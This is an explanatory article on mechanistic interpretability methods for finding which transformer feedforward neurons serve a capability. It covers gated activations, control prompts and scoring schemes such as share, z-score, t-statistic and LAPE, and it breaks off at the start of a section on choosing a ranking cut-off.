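# Using neuron activation magnitude to localise function in transformer feedforward layers

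## What a feedforward neuron is and why its activation is taken as a clue to its role

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict how a text continues, and in doing so acquires capabilities such as arithmetic, translation and summarising. Localisation means trying to show that one of these capabilities depends on a specific part of the model. Researchers often look for that part among the neurons of the model's feedforward layers. They run the model on prompts that call for the capability, record how strongly each neuron activates, and infer that the most active neurons serve it. Whether this inference is sound depends on what a neuron is and what its activation measures.

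Researchers want to know which neurons a capability depends on mostly for practical reasons. They could then explain some of the model's answers, edit the capability without retraining the whole model, or audit the model by watching those neurons while it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring, modification and the prediction of behaviour in new situations among the field's goals. It also distinguishes between taking a network apart to ask what each piece does and starting from a human concept to look for pieces that correspond to it. Ranking neurons by their activation on a chosen task is the second kind of work. Its risk is that some neurons will always rank highest, even if no part of the model matches the researcher's category.

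### Where the neurons sit

Almost all current language models are transformers or close relatives of them. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that represents it. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention brings in information from other tokens, in most models only earlier ones. The feedforward layer comes next and processes each token's vector separately. Both add their result to the vector instead of replacing it:

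$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FF}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The formulas leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each sublayer. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns this vector into a score for each possible next token.

This additive design makes localisation sensible to attempt. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that the stream at any point is the sum of what all earlier components have added, so a researcher can examine one component's share. The shares are not independent, however, because whatever an early layer adds becomes part of the input to every later one.

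### How an activation comes about

A feedforward layer consists of many neurons side by side. In the plain form, neuron $i$ has input weights $k_i$ and an output vector $v_i$, each as long as the token's vector $x$. Leaving out constant bias terms, the layer computes

$$a_i = \text{act}(k_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The dot product $k_i \cdot x$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when $x$ points in the direction of $k_i$. The classic choice for the function act is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on that token and sets how much of the output vector goes into the stream.

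A toy layer has two neurons, with $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (-1, 1)$, and output vectors $v_1 = (0, 3)$ and $v_2 = (4, 0)$. For a token with $x = (2, 1)$, the dot products are 2 and −1, so $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 0$, and the layer adds $2 \cdot (0, 3) = (0, 6)$ to the stream. For another token, with $x = (0, 1)$, the activations are 0 and 1, and the layer adds $(4, 0)$. Someone who recorded only the activations would see that neuron 1 is active for the first token and neuron 2 for the second. If the tokens came from two different tasks, that person might be inclined to assign each neuron to a task.

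Most current models use a gated form, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights, $g_i$ and $u_i$:

$$a_i = \text{act}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

The output is still the sum of $a_i v_i$. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, introduced several gated layers and compared them with plain ones of equal size and amount of computation. After full training, the error in filling in missing text, measured as log-perplexity, was 1.677 with ReLU, 1.636 with the gated layer SwiGLU and 1.633 with another, GEGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted SwiGLU. SwiGLU's activation function is Swish, $z/(1+e^{-z})$, which resembles ReLU but dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs.

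With a Swish gate, activations can be negative. Suppose the toy layer uses the old $k_1$ and $k_2$ as gate weights and adds $u_1 = (1, -3)$ and $u_2 = (1, 1)$. For $x = (2, 1)$, neuron 1's activation is $\text{Swish}(2) \times (-1) \approx -1.76$, and neuron 2's is $\text{Swish}(-1) \times 3 \approx -0.81$. Neuron 1 now subtracts its output vector from the stream, and neuron 2, which was at zero in the plain layer, also contributes. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain that strong activations can be positive or negative, and that Swish's small negative values sometimes matter to what a neuron does.

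They also point out that flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ changes the sign of the neuron's activation but not its contribution. The sign is therefore meaningless without the output vector. This is a good reason to rank gated neurons by activation magnitude, the absolute value of the activation, usually averaged over tokens and prompts. Ranking by the signed average would rank neurons with large negative activations too low and let a neuron's positive and negative activations cancel.

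A single model can have over a million candidate neurons. According to Qwen, its Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from August 2026, has 64 layers, each with a feedforward layer 17,408 neurons wide, for a total of 1,114,112 neurons. Each neuron has three weight vectors of 5,120 numbers, so together they account for about 17 billion of the model's 27 billion parameters. Many larger open models divide the feedforward layer into experts, which are separate blocks of neurons, and run only a few of them for any given token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists dozens of these models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, selects 16 of 896 experts per token. A neuron in an unselected expert has no activation on that token.

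### The key-value memory reading

The meaning of an activation does not follow from the formulas alone. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an interpretation that researchers still rely on. They noted that the plain feedforward formula is almost identical to that of a neural memory, an older design that stores key-value pairs and retrieves each value in proportion to how well its key matches the input. The only difference is that a neural memory scales the matches so that they sum to one. In this interpretation, the input weights $k_i$ are a key that detects some pattern in the text so far, the output vector $v_i$ is the response the layer writes into the stream when the pattern occurs, and the activation measures how well the text matches the pattern.

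"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" tested whether neurons respond to recognisable patterns in text. It used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer, and sampled ten neurons at random from each layer. For each of these 160 neurons, it computed the activation on every prefix (the opening words up to a given point) of every sentence in the training data and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and 65 to 80 percent of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. A neuron in layer 1 responded to text that ended in "substitutes", one in layer 13 to text that ended in a time range, and one in layer 16 to text about television shows. Surface patterns, such as a shared last word, dominated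 up to layer 9, and topics and relations became more common from layer 10 on.

The evidence is weaker for the other half of this interpretation, that the output vector holds a fitting response. Geva and colleagues converted each output vector into a ranking of possible next tokens and checked whether the top-ranked token was the one that followed in the neuron's strongest example. In the lower ten layers it almost never was. From layer 11 upwards, agreement rose to 3.5 percent, far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance but still a small minority of neurons. The test may understate agreement in the lower layers, since it assumes that they represent tokens in the same way as the final layer. A single neuron also seldom determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 percent of cases the layer's top prediction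 differed from that of every neuron in it.

The students saw only the 25 strongest cases for each neuron from a corpus of over 100 million tokens, so the patterns they found may not describe the moderate activations that a researcher trying to localise a function will mostly record on a task. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also suggests that one neuron can have several functions. For example, one neuron in layer 5 activated most strongly on text ending in "press", which included both players who press a button and the press that attends a football match.

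The key-value reading also applies to gated neurons. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) applied it to five models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and scored the neurons on a benchmark designed for sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express a model's activations as features meant to be easier for people to interpret. One of the tests trains a classifier to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment, from the activations. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons gave an accuracy of 0.876 and the autoencoder's features 0.879, but a transformer with random weights reached 0.837. The test therefore shows that the activations contain information about the text, but it is poor evidence that training gave each neuron a role.

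### Three claims inside one inference

The key-value reading makes it seem natural to infer a neuron's function from its activity. If a neuron is highly active on arithmetic prompts, its input weights have matched something in them, and the layer adds a large multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream. That vector presumably holds something useful for arithmetic, which would mean the neuron helps the model do arithmetic.

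By the formulas, a high activation means that $x$ matches the neuron's input weights and that the neuron adds a large multiple of its output vector to the layer's output. The size of that addition also depends on the output vector's length. A high activation does not guarantee that the addition is useful, because the activation depends only on $x$ and the input weights, not on the output vector or what later layers do with it. For example, a neuron that responds to digits but only raises the score of a closing bracket would still be among the most active neurons on any set of sums.

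"Serves" is also too vague to test. It can refer to at least three claims about a set of neurons, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for task T | The neurons activate more on T than on other inputs | Activations on T compared with activations on other tasks |
| Necessary for T | Removing the neurons damages T more than removing comparable neurons does | Performance on T without them, compared with performance without an equally large random set |
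| Separable from other tasks' neurons | The set overlaps little with the sets for other tasks, and its removal damages mainly T | The share of neurons in common, and performance on every task after the removal of each set |

A high average activation on T does not establish even selectivity, since a neuron can be highly active on everything. Checking selectivity takes only more recordings on different prompts. Testing necessity requires an intervention, usually ablation, in which the researcher replaces a neuron's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input and observes what changes. A substitute that takes less computation is an attribution score, which uses gradients or relevance as well as activation to estimate how much a neuron changes the output.

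A neuron can be selective for arithmetic without being necessary for it, because other neurons supply the same information or because, as Zhang and colleagues note, a later layer cancels what it added. A neuron can also be necessary without being selective. For example, removing a neuron that helps keep any sentence grammatical will hurt performance on arithmetic word problems along with everything else, and researchers who test only arithmetic will mistake it for an arithmetic neuron. Separability is the most demanding of the three claims, and usually what people mean by a model's "maths neurons". It can fail even where selectivity and necessity hold, for instance if the neurons needed for sums are also needed for reading dates.

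Another difficulty with separability is the choice of unit. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that networks divide naturally into neurons, because single neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. If they are right, two capabilities could rely on distinct mechanisms and still share most of their neurons. Heavy overlap would then be evidence against separable neurons, but it would not show that the two capabilities use the same mechanism.

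Activation is a popular signal largely because it takes little computation to obtain. A forward pass, one ordinary run of the model on a prompt, produces the activation of every neuron as a by-product. For Qwen3.8-27B, running a hundred prompts takes a hundred passes and yields values for all 1.1 million neurons. Ablating the neurons one at a time on the same prompts would take about 111 million passes. Gradients need far less computation than ablation, because one backward pass (a run of the computation in reverse) estimates the effect of every neuron at once. But the researcher must first choose which output to measure, such as the score of the correct answer. Activation requires no such choice, which is convenient for open-ended tasks like summarising, where no single token is the correct answer.

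Zhang and colleagues call the approach "magnitude analysis" and treat it as a first-pass screen that narrows the set of candidate neurons before more rigorous tests. That seems the right use for it, but it can miss relevant neurons. If the prompts do not get the model to exercise the capability, those neurons may stay inactive and be left out of the later tests.

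## Choosing the prompts and recording the activations

Which neurons rank as most active depends on the prompts the model reads, the value researchers record from each neuron, and the tokens they average over. Researchers make these choices before scoring the neurons. Their choices vary, so two studies of the same capability in the same model can start from quite different recordings.

### What to compare the task with

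The simplest design averages each neuron's activation magnitude over one set of prompts for the task, such as a few hundred sums. It needs no control prompts, but it cannot identify neurons that are highly active on any text. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for sets of neurons specific to school subjects and to languages in three models. They set aside the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest average magnitude over all their corpora, because removing those neurons damages performance in every domain.

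Recording activations on several labelled corpora reveals such neurons. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on single-language texts and estimated how often each neuron's activation exceeded zero. They then looked for neurons active mainly in one or two languages. The labels can also be graded. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, used passages from 18 genres, rated from 1 to 5 for how strongly each reads as a narrative, and correlated the ratings with each neuron's average activation. Such designs use natural text and cover many tasks at once. But corpora rarely differ only in their label, and a neuron may respond to any of the differences.

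A matched control removes some of these differences in advance. The idea comes from brain imaging. *Program Comprehension Does Not Primarily Rely On the Language Centers* (2023) describes a version in which people read twelve-word sentences, such as one about an unforeseeable earthquake, and then, at the same pace, lists of twelve pronounceable non-words, such as "bizby" and "acworrily". Brain regions that respond more to the sentences count as language regions. AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this contrast to language models, and *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) extends it to social reasoning and mathematics. The control limits how specific the result can be. Sentences have real words, grammar and meaning, and lists of non-words have none of these, so the contrast cannot show which of the three a neuron responds to.

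Minimal pairs differ in only one detail, as in "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", while topic, length and most of the vocabulary stay the same. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. They selected the 1 percent of units whose activation magnitude differed most between the two versions. Most of these units were entries of the residual stream, not feedforward neurons, but the design works for either. However, it finds only neurons that distinguish the two sentences. It will miss neurons the model needs to understand both, because they will be equally active on both.

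No single word turns off a capability like summarising, but a researcher can keep the material the same and change the instruction. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) gave models that process images and text the same images with instructions for four tasks, including captioning the image and reading the text in it. Differences in activation between the tasks therefore cannot come from differences between the images, although they could still come from the wording of the instructions.

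### Where in the neuron to measure

In a gated layer, a researcher can record a neuron's gate value, $\text{act}(g_i \cdot x)$, its up value, $u_i \cdot x$, or their product, which is the neuron's activation. Only the product multiplies the output vector. The gate value can seem the natural choice because it looks like an on-off switch and resembles the single activation of a plain layer. Counting how often a value exceeds zero also makes more sense with the gate value, since the product's sign means nothing by itself.

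A neuron's gate value and the product of its gate and up values can rank neurons in opposite orders. Suppose neuron A has a gate value of 2.0 and an up value of 0.1, and neuron B has 0.3 and −4.0. By gate value, A is almost seven times as active as B. But the products are 0.2 for A and −1.2 for B, so B multiplies its output vector by a number six times as large in magnitude.

Attempts to speed up models by computing only the most active neurons for each token provide evidence that the choice between gate value and product matters in practice. If both picked out the same neurons, a model should run equally well on either selection. Yin and Li (2026), in *SGA-Sparse*, kept a quarter of the neurons in each feedforward layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Choosing neurons by gate value reduced average accuracy on eight common-sense tests from 62.6 to 43.0 percent, while choosing by up value gave a result 12.9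 points better than that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prox*, ranked neurons by the product and kept the top 30 percent. In most of the models they tested, this raised perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next token, by less than 3 percent. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, likewise found that Gemma 3 models tolerated the most zeroing when the smallest products were zeroed.

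These experiments show that ranking neurons by gate value leaves out many that the model relies on, and averaging over tokens will not reliably bring them back. They do not compare the sets that the two measurements would select for a task. Retraining can overcome the gate's disadvantage. After Yin and Li retrained the model to run on only the 15 percent of neurons with the largest gate values, it did 1.5 points better than a model they had retrained with up values. For a model without such training, the product is the better choice.

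In code, the product is the input to the down-projection, the matrix that holds the output vectors. Armstrong and colleagues record it there but call it the "pre-activation", a term that usually means the value before the activation function. Readers comparing studies therefore have to check the formula each study uses.

### Which tokens to record

Recording activations while models read a prompt gives every model the same text, which makes the recordings easy to repeat. But a model can read a word problem without starting to solve it. If it writes out its working, much of the calculation happens on the tokens it generates. Recording on those tokens captures that calculation, but the text then varies between models and includes their mistakes. One compromise is to feed in a prewritten solution and record on its tokens. Another is to select neurons on one kind of text and check them on the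 other. Liu, Joshi and colleagues selected neurons on passages the models read, then confirmed that these neurons were also more active when the models wrote stories than when they wrote explanations.

Some researchers record activations only at the last token of a text. Wang and colleagues do so because the model predicts the next token from that position. Armstrong and colleagues average over all tokens, which suits texts that have no answer but gives low scores to neurons that activate on only a few tokens. For example, a neuron with an activation of 8 on the equals sign of a 40-token problem and zero elsewhere averages 0.2, so it ranks below a neuron that stays at 0.3 throughout.

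An average activation can also reflect how often an ordinary token appears. Liu, Joshi and colleagues applied their method to features from sparse autoencoders as well as to neurons. One feature in Gemma-2-2B, whose activation correlated at 0.86 with the narrative ratings, has the automatically generated description "punctuation and sentence endings". Narrative passages may simply contain more sentence endings per hundred tokens. Averaging separately over punctuation and other tokens would show whether the correlation persists.

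When prompts share an answer format, activations at the last token can reflect the answer instead of the subject. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues used full multiple-choice prompts and examined the model's representations at the final token. These grouped by the letter the model was about to answer, not by the content of the question. The vector at that position determines whether the model answers A, B, C or D, and a question on anatomy can have the same letter as one on algebra. A researcher who compared subjects there might therefore find neurons for letters, especially if one subject's answers were more often B.

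Armstrong and colleagues responded by removing the answer choices and the closing word "Answer:", and averaging over the tokens of the question. They give no figures for the pilot, and they changed the prompt and the choice of tokens together, so it is unclear which change was necessary. The new prompts also measure something slightly different, because the model reads a question without having to choose an answer. To study how the model chooses, a researcher could keep the options, shuffle them so that each letter is correct equally often in every subject, and check whether the same neurons rank highest among prompts with the same predicted letter.

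### A maths neuron that responds to digits

Shared vocabulary misleads in a similar way. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 2.0 on sums and 0.1 on encyclopaedia passages. The neuron could be responding to digits, to numbers in any notation, or to calculation. Four prompts are enough to distinguish these possibilities. The activations in the table are invented for illustration.

| Prompt | Digit neuron | Number neuron | Calculation neuron |
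|---|---|---|---|
| What is 47 plus 38? | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Is room 47 near room 38? | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| What is forty-seven plus thirty-eight? | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Is room forty-seven near room thirty-eight? | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |

All three neurons have similar activations on ordinary sums. Only the calculation neuron has a low activation on the question about rooms 47 and 38, which contains digits but no calculation. The digit neuron drops to 0.1 on the sum written in words. These controls can't distinguish a calculation neuron from one that detects the word "plus", because "plus" occurs only in the sums. Testing this requires two more prompts, a problem without the word ("Anna had forty-seven stamps and bought thirty-eight more") and a sentence with the word but no sum ("The flat has a kitchen plus a balcony"). Real neurons will seldom differ this clearly, and a partial drop suggests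 that a neuron responds to more than one feature.

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses the same pair of controls on sparse-autoencoder features that seem to detect relations such as cause or planning. Some passages express the relation without its usual cue words, and others contain the cue words without the relation. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) illustrates why both are necessary. Written-out reasoning contains the word "wait" more often than other text does, so a feature that responds only to that word can separate the two. Paraphrasing the texts that most activate a feature is a simple test for this, and it works for neurons too.

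Differences between conditions are not always due to vocabulary. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compared occurrences of the same tokens in different reasoning operations, and the model's representations still differed by operation. That result concerns whole vectors, not single neurons, but the same check can easily be applied to neurons by comparing activations only on tokens that occur in both conditions.

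### Language neurons that followed the script

The best-documented case of a neuron set that tracked surface form is a set of language neurons. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, selected these neurons with the method of Tang and colleagues, then converted the same sentences, for example in Hindi, into Latin letters and selected again. For languages written in non-Latin scripts, the overlap between the two sets (shared neurons divided by neurons in either set) was typically below 0.3, whereas neurons that tracked the language itself should have stayed the same. The neurons selected on the converted text also had close to zero overlap with those for English, so the model was not processing that text as English.

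A second experiment by Verma and colleagues makes it unlikely that the overlap was low because any repeated selection is unstable. They shuffled the words within each sentence, which preserves the script but destroys the word order, and selected neurons again. Overlap stayed moderate to high, and often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Korean. The neurons therefore seem to depend much more on script than on grammar. A researcher who had recorded activations only on ordinary Hindi text would have had no reason to doubt that the neurons were specific to the language rather than its script.

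### Template, length and source

Prompts for one task often share a template, and a neuron may respond to the template's wording rather than the task. Liu, Joshi and colleagues reduced this risk in their generation experiment by requesting stories and explanations on 90 topics in five different phrasings. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested for it by taking only grammatical sentences, randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical", and selecting units separately from two halves of the data. The two sets shared 1.03 percent of their units, compared with 63 to 95 percent when the labels were true. Units selected regardless of what the labels meant would have appeared in both sets.

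In their other control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs with words of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to this change overlapped by 13.33 percent with those for grammatical agreement, the matching of word forms between, for example, a subject and its verb. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax, because different types of agreement overlap with each other by 15 to 23 percent. But the margin is small, and agreement overlaps less with other grammatical phenomena (6 to 8 percent) than with this control. Some of the units probably respond to any unexpected word.

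Researchers should match prompts by length, because an average over a short prompt gives more weight to its first tokens, where a few neurons are often extremely active. They should measure length in tokens rather than words. A list of twelve non-words is longer in tokens than a list of twelve words, because a language model's tokenizer splits a string like "midaralbushu" into several tokens. Armstrong and colleagues cut their language corpora into segments of exactly 512 tokens. Where cutting would spoil the prompt, researchers can compare long and short prompts within the same task and distrust neurons whose activation varies with length.

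Their corpora were less well matched by source. The English came from Wikipedia articles, the code from a set of programming exercises, and the Spanish and Chinese from a collection of translations. A neuron that responds more strongly to the English corpus might therefore be responding to encyclopaedic prose rather than to English. One remedy is to select neurons using one source and test them on another. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons on Wikipedia text and tests them on both other Wikipedia text and FLORES+, which contains the same sentences in many languages.

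Checking the correlation within a single source can also show whether it partly reflects differences between sources. Liu, Joshi and colleagues kept only components whose correlation with the narrative ratings was at least 0.5 over all genres. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.21 among fables alone, and to between 0.34 and 0.45 among historical texts, so part of the original correlation may reflect genre. But the drop overstates the problem, because fables all have similar ratings and a narrow range lowers any correlation.

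### Whether the model can do the task

The model should score well above chance on the task, in the same format as the recorded prompts, because recordings from a model that fails show only which neurons are active while it fails. Verma and colleagues ran this kind of check by having larger models translate the converted text. The models translated it with considerable success, but their neuron sets still split by script, so a failure to understand the text does not explain the split.

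If a model solves only some of the prompts, a researcher can keep the recordings from those prompts alone. The solved prompts will tend to be easier and shorter, so the control prompts need to match them in difficulty and length. The researcher also needs to check the model's accuracy on the controls. A small model may add 47 and 38 correctly when the sum is written in digits but fail when it is written in words. Its calculation neurons might then have low activations on the worded sums, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that they respond to digits rather than to calculation.

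## Scoring the neurons and selecting a set

The recordings contain every neuron's activations on every prompt. To select a set of neurons from them, a researcher needs a score to rank the neurons and a cut-off for how many to keep. Zhang and colleagues describe magnitude analysis in this general form, with overall size, peak size and frequency of activation as common scores. The choice of score matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same neurons in opposite orders.

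The table shows three invented neurons. The maths, code and summarising columns give each neuron's mean activation magnitude on each task, and the three scores on the right are calculated from those means.

| Neuron | Maths | Code | Summarising | Share on maths | z-score on maths | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.41 | 0.60 |
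| C | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.22 | 1.01 |

### Size and frequency

The mean activation magnitude of neuron $i$ on task $d$ is

$$M_i^d = \frac{1}{|D_d|}\sum_{x \in D_d} \frac{1}{T_x}\sum_{t=1}^{T_x} |a_i(x,t)|$$

where $D_d$ is the set of prompts for the task and $T_x$ is the number of tokens in prompt $x$. It measures how large a multiple of its output vector the neuron adds, on average, while the model works on the task. For maths it ranks A first, then C, then B. A comes first only because it is highly active on everything. Its average on maths lies between its averages on code and summarising, so it shows no preference for maths at all. The score also ignores the length of the output vector, which is why Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, multiply the two when they estimate a neuron's contribution.

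Activation frequency is the share of the task's tokens on which the neuron's value exceeds zero:

$$p_i^d = P(a_i > 0 \mid \text{task } d)$$

Activation frequency is the fraction of tokens on which a neuron is active, regardless of the size of the activation. A neuron with an activation of 0.01 on every token has a frequency of 1, while a neuron that reaches 50 on one token in twenty and is inactive on the rest has a frequency of 0.05. In gated layers, researchers usually compute this score from the gate value.

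Frequency has the same weakness as mean magnitude when measured on one task alone. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) used as its baseline all neurons whose value stayed above zero throughout every sentence in a language. These sets were large and overlapped across languages, because a neuron that is active on everything meets this criterion for each language.

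An average frequency can also hide variation between prompts. Wang, Haddow and colleagues gave models the same sentences in ten languages and classified each neuron by whether its value at the last token exceeded zero in all, some, one or none of the languages. Almost no neuron stayed in the same class for every sentence. They take this as evidence that a neuron's role depends on the meaning of the input. But the criterion is very strict, since a neuron can change class when its value in one language moves from just above zero to just below it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against treating zero as a sharp boundary than against neurons having stable preferences.

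### Comparing a neuron with itself

The simplest way to discount neurons like A is to divide each neuron's magnitude on one task by its total over all tasks:

$$s_i^d = \frac{M_i^d}{\sum_{d'} M_i^{d'}}$$

This is the neuron's share for task $d$. With $K$ tasks, a neuron with no preference has a share of $1/K$ for each. Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by how far their share exceeds $1/K$. On maths the order is now B, C, A, the reverse of the order by magnitude. The division removes the neuron's own scale, so B comes first although its mean activation on maths is a tenth of A's.

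Because a share ignores scale, a neuron with magnitudes of 0.009, 0.001 and 0.001 has the same share as B, even though it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. A share also depends on which tasks are compared. If the researcher adds physics problems, on which B averages 0.9 and C is inactive, B's share for maths drops from 0.82 to 0.45 while C's stays at 0.50. C then ranks above B, although neither neuron's response to maths has changed.

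A z-score expresses the neuron's magnitude on a task as a distance from its own average:

$$z_i^d = \frac{M_i^d - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's magnitude over all samples. The score measures how unusual the activation is for that neuron. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses z-scores to compare neurons with very different typical activations. The values in the table come from treating the three tasks as three samples, and for maths they rank the neurons in the same order as the share does.

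The two scores do not always agree, because dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much the neuron varies. A's 9.2 on summarising has a z-score of 1.22, the same as C's 3.0 on maths, even though A's magnitude varies by less than 5 percent between tasks and C's is three times as large on maths as on summarising. With real prompts, the standard deviation also includes variation within each task, so a difference as small as A's would produce a high z-score only if the neuron's magnitude varied very little within each task.

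For a comparison of just two conditions, such as grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, researchers often use Welch's t-statistic:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar{m}_1 - \bar{m}_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2/n_1 + \sigma_2^2/n_2}}$$

The numerator is the difference between the neuron's average magnitudes in the two conditions. The denominator estimates how much that difference would vary from sample to sample, given the spread $\sigma$ within each condition and the number of prompts $n$. AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used this statistic to find units that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. Kryvosheieva and colleagues apply it to absolute activations at the last token. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* applies it to averages over all tokens. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*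 (2026) uses it to find feedforward neurons that respond to grammatical sentences.

A large t-statistic means that a difference is reliable, but the difference may still be small. Suppose a researcher records 200 maths prompts and 200 code prompts, and the standard deviation within each task is 0.5 for neuron A and 4.0 for neuron C. If mean activation is higher on maths by 0.2 for A and by 1.0 for C, then $t = 4.0$ for A and $t = 2.5$ for C. A ranks above C as a maths neuron, although its average activation is just 2 percent higher on maths than on code. More prompts would not correct this, because four times as many would double both t-statistics. Reporting the difference in means next to the t-statistic makes such cases easy to spot.

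### Entropy across many categories

With many categories, a researcher may want a single number for how concentrated a neuron's activity is. The best-known score of this kind is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from *Language-Specific Neurons*. Tang and colleagues ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and took the frequency $p_i^k$ with which each neuron's gate value exceeded zero in language $k$. They divided a neuron's frequencies by their sum, so that they add up to one, and computed the entropy of the result:

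$$q_i^k = \frac{p_i^k}{\sum_{k'} p_i^{k'}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_i = -\sum_k q_i^k \log q_i^k$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron is active in only one language, and reaches its maximum of $\log K$ if it is equally active in all $K$. With seven languages and natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.95. The entropy column in the table applies the same formula to shares of magnitude instead of frequencies, which Tang and colleagues tried as a variant. B has the lowest entropy, so it is the most selective of the three.

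Entropy does not identify which category a neuron prefers. A neuron with magnitudes of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 has the same entropy as B but prefers summarising. Low entropy also does not mean that a neuron prefers only one category. A neuron that is equally active in Chinese and Japanese and inactive in five other languages has an entropy of 0.69, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE counts such neurons as specific to each language that shares them. In LLaMA-2 70B, Tang and colleagues selected about 23,000 neurons, but the lists for the seven languages add up to about 34,500. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) deals with this by first using entropy to form a pool of selective neurons, then ranking the pool by activation frequency separately for each culture.

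Like the share, entropy gives a good score to neurons that are hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron's frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all frequencies, which was 0.515 in LLaMA-2 70B. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports corresponding values of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds. In these models, a neuron has to be active on more than half of a language's tokens to pass. A neuron that responds to a common Spanish word ending, and is active on a tenth of Spanish tokens and on none in other languages, would fail despite having an entropy of zero. The requirement favours neurons that stay active through most of a text, which may partly explain why the language neurons that Verma and colleagues selected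 with LAPE followed the writing system.

Counting only values above zero also discards information. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* describes two kinds of neuron that LAPE misses. One kind has positive values in every language but much larger ones in a single language. The other has mostly negative values that differ clearly between languages. To find both, the method compares full distributions. It measures how much the neuron's activation histograms overlap for each pair of languages, then splits the languages into the two groups whose histograms overlap least. It selects the neuron if even the most similar pair of languages from opposite groups overlaps very little. Between 63 and 72 percent of the English neurons it found had a negative average gate value on English text.

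LAPE also works poorly on the product of the gate and up values, which is the quantity that multiplies the output vector. Gate values exceed zero about 25 percent of the time, and the rate is about three times as high in the most active language as in the least active one. The product exceeds zero about 50 percent of the time in every language, because the up value can have either sign. The frequencies are therefore nearly equal across languages, and the entropy is close to its maximum for almost every neuron. A score based on absolute values or whole distributions suits the product better.

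LAPE remains in use, partly because it needs only forward passes and transfers easily to other categories. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, kept the formula but replaced texts in different languages with texts about six cultures. Testing whether the neurons LAPE selects are also necessary for their language requires ablation.

### Where to cut the ranking

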